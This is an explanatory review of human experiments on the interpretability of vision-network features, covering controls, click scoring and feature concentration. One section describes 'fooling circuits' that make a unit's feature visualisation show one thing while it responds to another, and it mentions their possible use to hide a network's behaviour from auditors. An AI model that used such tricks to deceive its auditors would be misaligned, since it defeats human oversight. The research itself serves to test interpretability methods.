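In Experiment II, Colin and colleagues tried to stop people from answering by category alone. For example, someone might rule out a picture of a monkey because all the minimally activating images show monkeys. For each trial, they searched the 400 least activating photographs for images from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones. When there weren't enough, they moved up a hierarchy of concepts, for instance from a breed of dog to dogs in general, and searched again. They took at most three such steps.

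If people had relied on category, this control should have lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points for single units and rose by 1.6 points for directions. The change was most noticeable for single units in the last stage of the network, where units are more likely to respond to whole categories. But the difference between the experiments was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so it's unclear how much people relied on category in Experiment I.

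The control was probably too weak to settle this, and the researchers call it only partly successful. A unit that responds to fish scales will have fish at the top of its ranking and few or none at the bottom. After several steps up the hierarchy, the program may match the fish with other animals, and a participant can still tell them apart by category.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* gives more direct evidence. Its control experiment, described in the first section, used photographs from the middle of the ranking as uninformative references. People still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), both significantly above chance.

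The paper uses these figures to correct an earlier comparison. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported about 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the vision transformer. But ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its control and the vision transformer about 26 points above its own, so measuring from the control scores instead of from 50% reverses their order.

But subtracting the baseline doesn't account for people who could both rule out the wrong image and recognise the right one. The formula for choosing by exclusion, $1-(1-p)(1-q)/2$, accounts for this overlap. The control scores imply that people could rule out an image on about $q=0.20$ of ResNet-50 trials and $q=0.07$ of vision transformer trials. Solving for $p$, the share of trials on which people recognised the right image, gives nearly equal values of 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for the vision transformer. The formula assumes that the two abilities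 are independent, which may not be true, but the result shows that the reversal depends on the method of correction.

### Pointing to the feature in a new image

In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) used a task in which people could not succeed by ruling out a wrong image. They showed people an explanation of a feature and asked them to click where the feature occurs in a new photograph.

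The features were directions learned by sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of six vision transformers. The explanation consisted of a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and a heatmap for each photograph. To make a heatmap, a program covers random parts of the photograph many times and records how the activation changes. The researchers picked one image from each of 559 broad categories, then tested the three features that mattered most to each network's prediction for that image. Each feature appeared in one or a few trials, so the researchers could test hundreds of features per network.

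They scored each click against the heatmap of the new photograph, which the participant didn't see. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a heatmap value no higher than at the clicked spot, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is then

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

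If 70% of the pixels lie below the average because the feature occupies a small area, a click at the 85th percentile scores $0.5+0.5\times 0.15/0.30=0.75$, and one at the 35th percentile scores 0.25.

The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but 0.5 is the score for clicking a pixel of average value. Uniformly random clicks would score $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$ on average, which is 0.40 in this example. Random clicks therefore score lower on small, concentrated features than on diffuse ones.

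The test had 228 participants, about 40 per network, and showed clear differences. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports the same clicks and a second test, in which other participants described about 300 features per network in their own words. The second test's agreement score measures how similar the descriptions of one feature are, using a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.

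| Network | Training | Clicks, score in % | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence in descriptions, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

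The last four are foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets so that others can adapt them to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are self-supervised, so they learn from images without human labels. All four scored lower than ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size. The smaller ViT-S scored about the same as DINOv3 and CLIP in the click test, so supervised training doesn't always give a large advantage.

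People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although that network ranked last on both the click test and agreement between people. A feature can evidently seem clear to several people who each interpret it differently.

The supervised networks, which learned to sort images into labelled categories, may have had an advantage in this test. The researchers selected features by their importance for ImageNet categories, which most often depend on a photograph's main object. A participant who always clicked on the main object could therefore do well without using the explanation, especially on networks whose features lie on that object. A comparison group that saw only the new photograph could measure how much this shortcut helps. The descriptions also favoured the supervised networks and didn't involve finding anything in a new image, which is some evidence that the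 ranking isn't just due to the shortcut.

### What the clearer networks have in common

Accuracy on ImageNet didn't predict which networks people found easier. The researchers also compared each network with human judgements of which of three images is the odd one out. Networks that agreed more with these judgements on broad distinctions between kinds of thing tended to be easier for people (correlation 0.84, p = 0.04). On a second set of broad judgements, the correlation was 0.71 and not statistically significant. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as those between similar photographs, made no clear difference.

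*Capability ≠ Interpretability* found an even stronger relationship with how concentrated the features are. The measure is

$$H=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\sum_i |x_i|\,/\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

where $x_i$ is the heatmap value at position $i$ and $n$ is the number of positions. In the wasp example from the first section, 49 of 196 positions have a value of 20 and the rest are zero. The ratio of the sums is then $980/140=7$, and $H=(14-7)/13=0.54$. If every position had the same value, $H$ would be 0, and if only one position had a value above zero, it would be 1.

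A network's average $H$ correlated at 0.91 with its click score and at 0.82 with the agreement between descriptions. The paper suggests that a concentrated feature gives people a definite place to look, while with a diffuse one they have to guess what several regions have in common. Zimmermann and colleagues had found almost no relationship between how localised a unit's activation was and how accurately people did the task, but they compared individual units in the two-choice task, and their participants had no heatmaps showing where a unit responded.

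These correlations each rest on only six networks, and the researchers tested many possible predictors, so one or two could easily look strong by chance. The networks also differ in training data, objectives and other respects. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?*, a 2026 workshop paper, makes a closer comparison between DINOv2 and a version adjusted to match human similarity judgements, and also includes DINOv3. The results trend in favour of the adjusted network, which weakly supports the idea that such adjustments make features clearer.

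### Feature visualisations that mislead

All these studies look for explanations that work better on average, whereas *Don't trust your eyes* examines how badly an explanation can fail. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if two units can have the same visualisation but respond differently to the images that matter.

They built such units on purpose. One of their constructions, a "fooling circuit", makes a unit respond to photographs of feathers while its feature visualisation shows a doughnut. It combines the existing feather unit $F$ and doughnut unit $D$ with a classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With a large constant $k$, we can write the new unit $A$ as

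$$A=\max(0,\,D-kE)+\max(0,\,F-k(1-E))$$

The table shows the result for $k=100$ and invented activations.

| Image | $D$ | $F$ | $E$ | New unit $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Synthetic doughnut | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Feature visualisation starts from random noise, which the classifier classes as synthetic. From then on, $A$ equals $D$, so the optimisation produces a doughnut. The researchers applied this method to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualisations show any picture, including the *Mona Lisa*.

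A second construction, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph. The researchers added units that respond only when the activation exceeds the range produced by the training photographs. In one layer of ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

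A company could in principle use such tricks to hide a network's behaviour from an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this will become a realistic threat. They built the circuits mainly to prove that a unit's visualisation can be completely unrelated to its normal behaviour.

The fooling circuit also shows why nobody can read every possible visualisation correctly. In a trial where the reference image is the synthetic doughnut and the query images are photographs of a feather and a doughnut, the right answer is the doughnut if the reference explains $D$, and the feather if it explains $A$. The reference image is the same for both units, so a participant with no other information has to be wrong about one of them, whatever their skill or strategy.

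The paper's mathematical results show that, for whole families of functions, feature visualisation can guarantee correct predictions only if we already know a lot about the network, for example that its functions have a particular simple form.

### Why people still score above chance

In the first laboratory experiment, people scored 82% with synthetic references for units from one ordinary network, whereas the proof covers every possible unit. If most ordinary units respond to photographs roughly as their visualisations suggest, people will usually guess correctly, but they will have no guarantee of being right about a particular unit.

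Average accuracy can be high even when some units are very misleading. If people were right about 90% of ordinary units and wrong about every misleading one, an overall accuracy of 82% would mean that about 9% of the units were misleading. Scores for individual units are more informative. The lowest score with synthetic images in that experiment was four out of ten, so there was no unit that nearly everyone got wrong. But 45 units are too few to rule out that nearly everyone would get a few per cent of a network's units wrong.

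Ordinary networks may have a milder version of the same problem, since Geirhos and colleagues found that an unmanipulated InceptionV1 processes synthetic images and photographs along different paths. They still consider feature visualisations useful, and suggest building networks whose structure makes the visualisations more reliable.

Showing participants photographs as well would expose both constructions. The top photographs for unit $A$ show feathers, which clearly conflict with a synthetic doughnut, so a participant who sees both kinds of image has a reason to distrust the explanation. But photographs have a similar limit, because two units can respond identically to every photograph in a dataset and still respond differently to one outside it.
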